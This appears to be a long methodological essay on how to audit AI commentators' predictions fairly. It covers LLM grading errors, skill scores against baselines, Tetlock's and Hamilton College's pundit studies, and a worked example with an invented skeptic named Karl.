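In *Hall of Fame*, Karpathy describes the grades as measuring how well each comment predicted the future. But on the results page, one commenter got an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War, and another got a B with a note that the comment made "no strong prediction". The ranking seems to reward people for knowing their subject and explaining it correctly, which is valuable but different from forecasting.

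Some people also rank highly on very little evidence. The person in sixth place has three grades, two of them for comments made on the same day about the messaging app Telegram. Karpathy used a score like the film site IMDb's, which normally moves an average based on few ratings toward the middle, but here the adjustment was too weak.

A different problem with marks out of ten is that a model can give a high mark to a prediction it has just described as doubtful. For *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt had three AI assistants grade a list of predictions. The first was that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video and lead in AI world building. ChatGPT wrote that rivals had narrowed the gap, which is nearly the opposite of consolidating a lead, but still gave the prediction 8 out of 10.

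### o3-mini against a human

Neither Goldblatt nor Karpathy published a comparison between the model's grades and a human's. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) includes one, based on a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about each year up to 2026. A human evaluator graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024, then tried to automate the grading with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The human's grades were as follows.

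| Human's grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The evaluation gives the three sums in the last column as 19, 8 and 6. A reader corrected the 8 and the 6 to 9 and 7, but then gave the grand total as 37 instead of 35. People who check a model's work can make errors too, and a spreadsheet formula would have prevented both mistakes.

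The human had noted 33 predictions. The model listed 29, and the human accepted 23 of them, including two that the human had missed. One of those two contained the word "predict". The model therefore caught about two thirds of the 35 predictions that either of them found. It merged several predictions into one, invented deadlines, and missed some statements entirely, such as one that AIs would not cleverly deceive humans in 2024.

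The model did worse at grading. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), its scores for the 2022 and 2023 predictions differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. Going by the table, marking all 19 of those predictions as ambiguous would have given an average difference of 0.74, and marking them all as right would have given only 0.47. The model also graded a prediction about 2030 and gave a plausible account of events that had not happened.

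This comparison doesn't show how well current models would do, because it used o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and had no web search. The evaluator thought web search might reduce the gap to about 0.2. The human's grades are also an imperfect standard, because the human graded everything in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

### When the models disagree

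Newer models can search the web, but they still give different verdicts on the same claim. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 study, had five leading models judge 997 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company. Lenz ran the study and has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot isn't enough, but it published the verdicts on each claim.

All five models gave the same verdict on 37% of the claims. On 23%, at least two models differed by two or more steps on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, just below the 0.80 that researchers usually want before relying on such ratings. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it measured disagreement but couldn't show which model was right.

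The choice of model can change a hit rate a great deal, as the verdicts on these claims show.

| Model | "True" | "True" or "Mostly True" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 67% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 73% |

If one commentator had made all these claims, an auditor who counted only "True" would score them at 32% accuracy with Sonar and 60% with Gemini. Counting "Mostly True" as well narrows the range to 60–73%. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether a claim is "True" or "Mostly True", and an auditor can reduce it by using fewer categories.

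Majority verdicts of "True" or "False" were unanimous about half the time, but majority verdicts in the three middle categories were unanimous only 5% to 11% of the time. If the same holds for Goldblatt's dataset, its middle verdicts, those between "supported" and "contradicted", are the least reliable.

The models also rated their confidence out of 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10, so a single model's rating is not much use. The lowest of the five ratings is useful because it tracks disagreement between the models. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims where every model gave at least 9, compared with 54% where at least one gave 6 or less.

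Commenters on Hacker News heavily criticized an earlier version of the study after kostaj (2026) shared it there in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. They objected that the prompt didn't define its labels and didn't let the models answer "don't know". kostaj replied that the researchers had tried such an option, but felt that models were using it to avoid hard questions. The July version defines the labels and asks for reasoning before the verdict, but still forces the models to choose a label. An audit of predictions can't force a choice, because a model would then have to invent an outcome for every claim that is still open. Another commenter asked how often a model gives different verdicts on the same claim, which an auditor can measure by running each claim several times.

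### The human spot-check

When models score an archive, people need to check for missing claims and wrong verdicts. To find missing claims, someone can extract claims by hand from 20 random posts before seeing the model's list. Luu's list of Zitron's predictions needs the same check. At the dataset's average number of claims per post, this would produce about 94 claims, enough to tell whether the model misses a few percent of them or nearly a third.

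To check the model's verdicts, two people should independently judge a random sample of claims. They should see each claim's date and surrounding paragraph, but not the model's answer. Metropolitansky and Larson did something similar for one part of their extraction test. They labelled 80 claims without looking at the model's output, which disagreed with their labels on five (6%). With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The human raters also need practice. When three people sorted sentences from the chatbot answers used in that test into those with and without factual claims, their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

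The sample should include enough claims with each verdict to estimate both error rates, because the model may be wrong more often about one verdict than the other. Suppose it marks 700 of 1,000 predictions as true and 300 as false, and the raters check 100 of each. They overturn 20 of the "true" verdicts and 5 of the "false" ones. The corrected number of true predictions is then 700 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.05, or 575, so the hit rate falls from 70% to about 58%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

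The raters should also review claims on which the models disagree or report low confidence, but exclude them from the error rate because they are harder than average. For Marcus, they should also judge all 63 claims about the bubble, which would take each rater about five hours.

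## Comparing a skeptic with other forecasters

To judge from a hit rate whether a commentator is worth reading, an auditor also needs to know how another forecaster, or a simple rule, would have done on the same questions. A hit rate of 58% could be excellent on hard questions, such as which start-ups would fail within a year, but poor on easy ones, such as whether chatbots would still make mistakes.

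### Caplan's bets and Yegge's guesses

Luu's 2022 study of futurists shows how much a hit rate depends on what someone chooses to predict. The people Luu took from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists all did badly, so for comparison he added a few people he remembered as having been right.

| Forecaster | How Luu chose them | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Wikipedia's list | 3% |
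| Patrick Dixon | Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller, Gerard O'Neill | Wikipedia's list | About 0%, from few predictions |
| John Naisbitt, Alvin Toffler | Wikipedia's list | Mostly too vague to score |
| Steve Yegge | Memory | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan | Memory | 100% |
| Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders | Memory | No dates to score |

Caplan's 100% comes from his own count of 23 bets, all of which he won. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, noticed that Caplan had offered odds of 1 to 100 on one of them, so winning it was no surprise. Caplan was also lucky at least once. He bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. But most of the bets were at even odds, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain his record.

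Yegge made his nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing. Many weren't obvious at the time, and his biggest miss was predicting that languages based on Lisp, an old programming language, would take over. A reader in 2004 who wanted to know what programmers would be doing in 2014 would have learned more from his list than from 23 safe bets. As Luu says, Caplan's method of betting against other people's unrealistic claims can't forecast a big change until it is already very likely.

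You can't tell from 100% and 50% which man is the better forecaster, because the two men answered different questions. Luu also picked Yegge for having been right, which weakens the comparison between Yegge and the futurists. Luu replies that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. That helps, but the study can't show that people with Yegge's kind of expertise usually beat futurists, because Luu didn't sample such people.

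He also took a quick, informal look at well-known pessimists, and they seemed no more accurate than the optimists. Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted famines for the 1970s, and when they didn't arrive he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### The skill score

The skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on the baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

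A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

Alice, the invented commentator who was too sure of a bankruptcy, had a Brier score of 0.27 on three predictions. Answering 50% to all three would have given 0.25, so her skill score was 1 − 0.27/0.25, or −0.08. She then cut her Brier score to 0.0081 by adding 97 predictions that were bound to come true. A sensible baseline would also give those 97 a probability of 99.99% and keep 50% for the other three. Its Brier score would be 0.0075, so Alice's skill score would still be −0.08.

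This works only if the baseline also predicts the obvious outcomes. Alice would have a skill score of 0.97 against a rule that assigns 50% to every question, including the 97 certainties.

Another forecaster can also be the baseline. Political Wire's *Ranking the Election Forecasts* (2014) lists Brier scores for seven forecasts of that year's American elections, from 0.024 for Daily Kos to 0.043 for the Princeton Election Consortium. All seven scores are much better than Alice's, probably because many of the races were never in doubt. If Daily Kos and Princeton covered the same races, Daily Kos has a skill score of 0.44 against Princeton, and the difficulty of the races can't explain that.

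### "No change" and "the trend continues"

For an AI skeptic, the natural baseline is "no change", the forecast that models still won't be able to do at the deadline what they can't do today. For an optimist, it is "the trend continues", which extends recent growth at the same rate. Each commentator then has to beat the simple baseline that matches their own view. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. If "no change" would have got 15 of them right, he beat the baseline by only one prediction.

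On financial questions, the skeptic is usually the one who predicts a change. Under the "no change" rule, OpenAI stays in business, so the rule beats Zitron in every year that he predicts a collapse and none happens. To beat the rule, he would have to predict the crash correctly and come fairly close on the date.

The auditor should therefore score everybody against both rules and use the stronger one as the baseline. The details of both rules should be settled before scoring. A trend measured over the past six months can give a very different forecast from one measured over five years, and a yes-or-no rule needs a probability, such as 90%, before it can have a Brier score.

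### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock tested experts against rules like these for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting to predict events around the world. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

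Published figures for the study's size differ. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, gives 82,361 predictions, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock give about 28,000 in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Both figures may be right, because 82,361 probabilities at three per question would come from about 27,500 questions.

According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

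Tetlock's figures, quoted in Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives*, show that optimists and pessimists were both overconfident. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them happened. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% of them happened.

The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who knows one big thing and applies it everywhere, and "fox", for someone who knows many things and is comfortable saying "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple rules too, though not by much.

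Caplan, who had based much of his own research on the idea that experts are right and the public is wrong, objected to Tetlock's choice of questions. He pointed out in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out any that experts would find dumb, which excluded everything on which they had reached a solid consensus. One reader compared this to betting on sport, where it is easy to predict that the champions will beat a weak team but much harder to predict whether they'll win by more than the bookmakers expect.

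Caplan is right that experts would look better against random guessing if the questions were easier. But his objection doesn't explain why they failed to beat the "more of the same" rule, which was scored on the same hard questions.

### What the experts said when they were wrong

*Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock (2005), describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq defended their failed predictions that it would uncover weapons of mass destruction and meet little resistance. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said Iraq had moved them to Syria. Some admitted the error but called it the right mistake to make, because underestimating Saddam Hussein would have been more dangerous. Others said removing him would be worthwhile in the end. Tetlock found similar defences in the other controversies he studied.

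AI commentators can use all of these excuses. Zitron's admirers use the first when they call him early, and somebody who predicted an AI catastrophe that didn't happen can use the third. An excuse may be true, since it can be prudent to prepare for something unlikely. But someone who thinks a danger is unlikely and worth preparing for can give it a probability in advance, such as 10%. If they said it would happen, the auditor should record a miss and note the excuse beside it.

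Tetlock tried to keep such arguments out of the scores by asking many people many questions and applying the same rules to all of them. He reasoned that any one question might be unfair to someone, but that the unfairness should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. An auditor can't rely on this with only 30 predictions from one newsletter.

### The Hamilton College study of pundits

Tetlock's experts answered his questions anonymously. In 2011, five students at Hamilton College in New York instead collected predictions that famous people had already made in public. Their paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air* (Donaldson, Doubleday et al.), started with 22 widely read newspaper columnists and 36 frequent guests on three Sunday television programmes, a total of 56 people because two were on both lists. The students drew 25 of them at random and later added the columnist George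 Will because he was so prominent.

The sample for each person was generally up to 20 randomly chosen columns, or transcripts of all their appearances if there were no more than 20, from September 2007 to December 2008. Two students coded each person separately and then agreed on a list of predictions. They used a dictionary of predictive phrases to rate the wording of each prediction from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will certainly happen), with 3 counted as a hedge. The final score was the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total including hedges, and multiplied by ten. The economist Paul Krugman came first with 15 right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, for a score of 8.2 out of 10.

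The study's *Executive Summary* reports 472 predictions in all. Six of the 26 people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 could have gone either way. (The press release, Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, has nine better, two worse and 14 neither, which adds up to only 25.)

The students made a statistical mistake, but it doesn't change who the six were. They calculated the chance of getting exactly the observed number of hits, while the usual test uses the chance of getting at least that many. They thought their version was stricter, but it is more lenient. With the usual test, the chance of matching the weakest of the six by flipping coins is 3.3% rather than 2.7%, still under the customary 5% cutoff.

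The larger problem is the coin-flip baseline, which is fair only if each prediction was about as likely to fail as to succeed. Donaldson and colleagues admit that several of the top scorers made "easy" predictions, such as columnist Maureen Dowd's prediction that many American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time. The test also counted hedges as failures. Kathleen Parker had four predictions right, two hedged and none wrong, and the students couldn't distinguish her record from coin flips.

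They also found that liberals predicted better than conservatives, even after they removed predictions about the November 2008 election. They were reluctant to generalize, because the period had favoured the Democrats. A commenter on *I am considerably more skeptical of op-eds and other punditry* said the basic problem was that the predictions weren't independent. Another suspected that most of Krugman's predictions amounted to saying the financial crisis would be really bad. If so, his 15 correct predictions are closer to one large success and a few small ones.

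### What carries over to AI

The Hamilton method suits AI commentary because Zitron and Marcus also choose their own subjects and rarely give probabilities. An auditor could draw 25 AI commentators at random, read 20 pieces by each, and have two people code every piece. The audit would have the same problem that many predictions depend on a shared outcome. AI companies mostly boomed from 2024 to late 2026, so financial pessimists would score badly for much the same reason that Republicans did in 2008. One crash could reverse the ranking.

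Luu found that people who applied one or two big ideas to everything predicted poorly, whether or not the ideas were correct. Tetlock's results for such forecasters, whom he called hedgehogs, were similar. Zitron could be called a hedgehog, but so could an optimist who expects bigger models to solve every problem, and these findings describe groups rather than individuals. A commentator's past predictions are much better evidence of their accuracy than their style of thinking.

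Tetlock's results on distant forecasts apply less clearly to AI. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said that people forecasting five years ahead find it very hard to do much better than chance, and that those who manage it don't beat simple extrapolation. That is a reason to distrust confident claims about AI in 2031 from either side. But Luu thinks technological trends can be easier to forecast than political events. Someone in 1980 could have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, while the Arab Spring depended on a series of coincidences.

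The record of forecasts for 2025 shows that predicting "no change" is also a much weaker rule for AI capabilities than it was for politics.

### The optimists' record for 2025

In a yearly review on LessWrong, Taylor graded 12 predictions about AI in 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the other was Taylor's own. The correct prediction was Marcus's, about his tasks with Brundage.

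The optimists' misses should be scored the same way as the skeptics'. One person gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Taylor marked the prediction false. It adds 0.36 to the sum of squared gaps, whereas a 100% forecast would have added 1.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense" and set aside the number of lines as a poor measure. Line count may be a poor measure of usefulness, but it is a natural reading of what Amodei said. An auditor who holds Zitron to his words should decide whose code counts, and how to count it, before grading Amodei.

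One hit in 12 can't be treated as the hit rate of AI optimists, because Taylor calls the year's collection a convenience sample. Taylor also warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive things from AI. People who expect an uneventful year have little reason to announce it. A commenter suggested gathering every prediction by the hundred or so most influential AI commentators and having a language model grade them. That would prevent an auditor from picking out the wild predictions, but excitable people would still make more predictions than calm ones.

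A survey avoids part of this problem because everyone answers the same questions. At the end of 2024 and early in 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results. The table compares their median forecasts with a forecast of no change. The first five rows are AI benchmarks, and where OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score, the table uses the higher figure.

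| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
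| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters expected too much progress on fixing software and too little on cybersecurity, and were almost exactly right about mathematics. They did better than a forecast of "no change" on every question except the last, where they expected far more public concern than there was. A skeptic would have done badly in 2025 by predicting that the models would not improve, but well by predicting that most Americans would go on worrying about other things.

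The revenue forecast was the biggest surprise, because the respondents were unusually bullish and still guessed only about half the true figure. A forecast that the trend would continue would also have been too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the $6.4 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were actually earning at the end of 2024, which was more than the survey's starting figure, gives only $19.2 billion.

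Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within only 58% of the ranges for revenue, but about 86% of those for research, software and computer use. The same people can be overconfident about business and slightly too cautious about benchmarks, which is another reason to score the subjects separately.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, so nobody could score it.) The Brier score is 0.26, which gives a skill score of −0.03 against a baseline of 50% for every question. Against a "no change" baseline that gives each rise a 10% chance, the skill score is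 0.68. Three questions are too few to judge how good these forecasters are, but anyone who reports the 0.68 should say which baseline it uses.

### "The hypers were wrong too"

Zitron's defenders are often right that the people hyping AI were wrong too. Musk wrongly forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2025, but his error doesn't make Zitron right that models would stop improving. Both forecasts can fail, because models can improve a great deal without becoming superhuman.

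The exception is when two people make exactly opposite predictions, as Marcus and Musk did about AGI in 2025. Musk's miss then counts as a hit for Marcus, and an impressive one if many informed people had agreed with Musk.

The reply is stronger when a reader is deciding whom to trust. If Zitron got a quarter of his predictions right and the optimists got a tenth of theirs right on equally hard questions, it would be odd to dismiss him and listen to them. But comparing Zitron's misses in Luu's audit with the optimists' misses in Taylor's review can't show who is more accurate, because Luu and Taylor scored different questions and neither drew a random sample.

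Even on the same question, the ranking can depend on how the auditor measures error. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a skeptic, Ivan, had forecast $6 billion for the combined revenue in the survey, and an optimist, Judy, had forecast $100 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ivan was closer in dollars, since he was off by about $24 billion and Judy by about $70 billion. But Judy was closer in proportion, since her forecast was too high by a factor of three and Ivan's was too low by a factor of five. Proportion is probably the better measure for a company whose revenue can triple in a year. Tripling the previous year's revenue would have given a closer forecast than either Ivan's or Judy's.

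## A fair audit worked through with numbers

Karl is an invented AI skeptic, and the numbers about him are also invented. He published 300 newsletter posts between January 2022 and December 2025, 75 a year. An auditor wants to know how often his predictions come true.

### Writing the rules first

Before opening the archive, the auditor publishes these rules.

| Rule | What the auditor decides |
|---|---|
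| Sampling frame | All 300 posts, but no interviews or social media |
| Sample | 15 random posts from each year, 60 in all |
| Cut-off date | Outcomes as they stood on 30 November 2026 |
| Scorability | Karl's own words must fill both blanks in "This was false if ___ by ___" |
| Verdicts | True, false or open, with a note beside any false claim that was a near miss |
| Raters | Laura, who pays for Karl's newsletter, and Mike, who has criticized it in public |
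| Split verdicts | Nina, who has no strong view of Karl, decides without knowing who voted which way |
| Agreement | The target is a kappa of 0.70. If the raters fall short, the auditor reports it and keeps their verdicts |
| Baseline | "No change" |

Researchers call this preregistration, but they have used the word for different documents written at different times, according to *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs*. *TOP 2025*, a set of guidelines on open research (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), therefore asks researchers to say which documents they shared and when, relative to events such as first seeing the data. Karl's auditor should give the dates when they published the rules, drew the sample and first looked up an outcome.

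Karl's posts and most of the outcomes are already public, so the auditor can't write the rules before the data exist. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for studies of existing data. The auditor should at least list the posts they have already read and the predictions they remember, because someone who remembers that Karl was wrong about three company mergers could write a rule that happens to include all three.

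An auditor could also keep drawing samples until one made Karl look bad. To prevent this, the rules can require the random draw to use the following Saturday's winning lottery numbers.

Publishing its rules would already put this audit ahead of much academic work. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) found 200 articles in four leading psychology journals in which people sorted material such as interviews into categories. Only 46 came with a sufficiently detailed manual for the sorting.

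### From 300 posts to 33 claims

The 60 posts contain 180 statements about the future. Many are repeats, and merging them leaves 70 distinct claims.

Deciding which claims to merge takes judgment. Karl writes in one post that AI companies will have to cut their prices, and in another that Quillwater, an invented AI company, will have to cut its prices. A hurried reader might merge these, but they are two claims, because Quillwater could cut its prices while its rivals raised theirs. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on how to divide up the material separately from agreement on the verdicts. To check the first, two people could each extract and merge the claims from the same ten posts, then compare their lists.

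The auditor then discards 25 of the 70 claims as unscorable or nearly certain. The table gives the reasons and the verdicts the claims would have received on a generous reading.

| Reason | Claims | True | False | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing to measure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged with "may" or "could" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Almost certain to come true | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
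| Depended on a condition that has not been met | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 9 | 5 | 11 |

Nine of the 14 discarded claims with a generous verdict came true, so the filter removed more successes than failures. Three of the nine were almost true by definition, but Karl's readers may reasonably want to see the other six.

A table of totals isn't enough for that. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews of existing studies, recommends listing each study that seemed to qualify but was left out, with the reason, and being open about any exclusion that others might dispute. Karl's auditor should do the same for all 25 claims.

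That leaves 45 scorable claims. Twelve have deadlines after 30 November 2026, so they are open, and the raters grade the other 33.

### Three claims as the raters see them

One person writes the resolution rules without looking up what happened. A second person then collects the evidence, and both raters get the same file. Here are three of the 33 claims, with the prediction in italics.

| | Prices | Accountancy exam | Court cases |
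|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Business | Abilities | Reliability |
| Date of post | 14 March 2024 | 6 February 2023 | 10 April 2024 |
| Quotation in context | "Quillwater has put its prices up again, and its customers are furious. *It will have to cut the price of the basic plan before the year is out.* Nobody pays $30 a month for a toy." | "Quillwater says its model is nearly ready to do your accounts. *It won't pass the national accountancy exam this year or next.* It can't even split a restaurant bill." | "I asked Quillwater's assistant fifty legal questions, and it invented a court case in nine of its answers. *A year from now it will be just as bad.*" |
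| Resolution rule | False if the list price of the basic plan did not fall by 31 December 2024. Temporary discounts don't count. | False if a Quillwater model reached the pass mark on a full paper, marked by an independent examiner, by 31 December 2024. | False if independent testing between March and May 2025 found invented cases in fewer than 15% of answers. |
| Evidence | Saved copies of the pricing page show $30 until 8 September and $20 afterwards. | In October 2024 the exam board gave the model 71%. The pass mark was 60%. | A law school asked 1,000 questions and found invented cases in 12% of answers. A law firm asked 80 and found them in 19%. |
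| Verdict | Laura: true. Mike: true. | Laura: false. Mike: false. | Laura: true. Mike: false. Nina: false. |

The surrounding sentences matter most for the third claim. "Just as bad" is too vague to score by itself, but Karl had just reported a rate of 18%, so the rule could set a threshold slightly below that.

Laura and Mike still disagreed, because the rule doesn't cover conflicts between tests. Laura relied on the law firm's test and Mike on the law school's. Nina chose the law school's because it was much larger. A better rule would have specified in advance to go by the largest test.

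Raters will ask about gaps like this. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), two people coded the documentation of AI models and benchmarks. The researchers gave both coders every answer in the same words and logged it. One clarification came after the coding had begun, and it changed both coders' judgments but didn't bring them closer together. Laura and Mike should therefore practise first on claims from the 240 posts outside the sample, so that most of their questions come up before the real grading starts.

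### Two raters and a tie-breaker

Laura and Mike grade the 33 claims separately.

| | Mike: true | Mike: false |
|---|---|---|
| Laura: true | 12 | 4 |
| Laura: false | 2 | 15 |

Laura and Mike agree on 27 of the 33, or 82%. Laura says "true" 16 times and Mike 14 times, so by chance they would agree on (16/33 × 14/33) + (17/33 × 19/33), or about 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.818 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.63.

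This is below the target of 0.70, which Conry-Murray and colleagues describe as a common threshold. But the shortfall isn't alarming. When they simulated two reasonably good coders choosing between two equally common categories, the coders agreed 82% of the time and their kappa averaged only 0.67. With just 33 claims, Laura and Mike's kappa also has a margin of error of about 0.26.

An auditor could reach a kappa of 0.70 without improving the grading. One way is to add an easy category. If Laura and Mike had also labelled the 25 discarded claims "unscorable" and agreed on every one, their kappa would have been 0.84. Another way is to hire several raters and report only the pair that agreed best. In the simulations with six mediocre raters, at least one pair reached 0.70 in 52% of runs. The auditor should therefore calculate kappa only on the 33 graded claims and report it for every pair of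 raters.

Nina then settles the six splits, marking two claims true and four false. Karl's final score is 14 out of 33, or 42%.

### The interval around 42%

Another 60 posts would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the score could be off because of chance. The usual textbook formula works badly for small samples. For someone with no hits in four predictions, it gives a hit rate of exactly 0% with no margin of error. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval as one of two better choices for small samples:

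(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the hit rate (14/33), n is the number of resolved claims (33), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.43 ± 0.16, or about 27% to 59%. For zero hits in four resolved claims, it gives 0% to 49%.

Roughly, the interval contains the true hit rates that would make 14 out of 33 unsurprising. If Karl's predictions came true only 20% of the time, he would get 14 or more right in fewer than one audit in 300. If they came true half the time, he would get 14 or fewer right in about one audit in four. The auditor can therefore say that Karl does better than 20%, but not that he is wrong more often than right.

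The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the claims are independent, and claims from one post often aren't. If Karl predicts in the same post that Quillwater will lose customers and that it will cut staff, both will probably come true or neither will. Suppose the 33 claims mostly came in pairs like this, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair. Statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5, or 1.5. The 33 claims would then count as 22 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 24% and 63%.

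A computer can estimate this without anyone guessing the correlation. It draws 60 posts at random from the sample, allowing repeats, calculates the hit rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Benchmark Contamination* similarly grouped documents by the organization that published them. Grouping Karl's claims by post won't account for the correlation between claims in different posts that all depend on one event, such as a market crash, so the auditor should group those claims by event.

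The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the "no change" rule got 20 of the same 33 claims right. Karl and the rule gave different answers on 16 claims, of which Karl got five right and the rule got 11. If Karl and the rule were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 21% of the time. The rule looks better than Karl, but 33 claims are too few to be sure.

### Claims that are still open

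Once the 12 open claims are resolved, Karl's score will be between 14 out of 45 (31%), if they all fail, and 26 out of 45 (58%), if they all succeed.

The Wilson interval allows for the luck of the sample but ignores the open claims, which these bounds account for. To allow for both, the auditor can calculate a Wilson interval around each bound and take the lowest and highest ends. That gives a wide range, 20% to 71%, but it covers the worst and best cases.

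The open claims matter even more in a real list. In *Predictions*, Miessler publicly tracks 85 of his own predictions, of which 25 are correct, 7 are wrong or partly wrong, and 53 are open. He got 78% of the resolved ones right, but his final figure could be anywhere from 29% to 92%, depending on how the open ones turn out.

The auditor shouldn't assume that Karl's open claims will succeed at the same rate as the resolved ones. The open claims have later deadlines, and seven of the 12 are about business. The audit should list them with their due dates so that anyone can update the score.

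### Splitting the score by subject

Karl's overall score mixes his three doubts about AI, so the auditor also reports them separately.

| Subject | Resolved | True | Hit rate | 95% interval | Open | If all open claims fail or succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% | 3 | 20–40% |
| Reliability | 9 | 6 | 67% | 35–88% | 2 | 55–73% |
| Business | 12 | 5 | 42% | 19–68% | 7 | 26–63% |
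| All | 33 | 14 | 42% | 27–59% | 12 | 31–58% |

Karl may be good on reliability and bad on abilities, but the evidence for this is weak. If two verdicts in each group had gone the other way, he would have scored 44% on reliability and 42% on abilities. Even if he were equally accurate on both, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would appear about 9% of the time. Comparing three pairs of subjects also makes it more likely that at least one pair will show a large gap by chance.

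The auditor could draw another 60 posts from outside the sample, skipping any that Laura and Mike practised on. These posts would yield fewer new claims, since Karl repeats himself. But if the groups doubled in size and the percentages stayed the same, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### Inviting Karl to object

Karl should see the claims before the raters grade them. Journalists have a similar custom. An older edition of the BBC's *Fairness, Contributors and Consent* guidelines says people facing a strong and damaging critique should normally have a right of reply.

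*Registered Reports* describes researchers who went further when they repeated earlier psychology experiments. Before anyone collected data, the editors invited at least one of each experiment's original authors, if any were still alive, to review the plan. Most of those invited sent a review, and the researchers used the comments to improve their designs.

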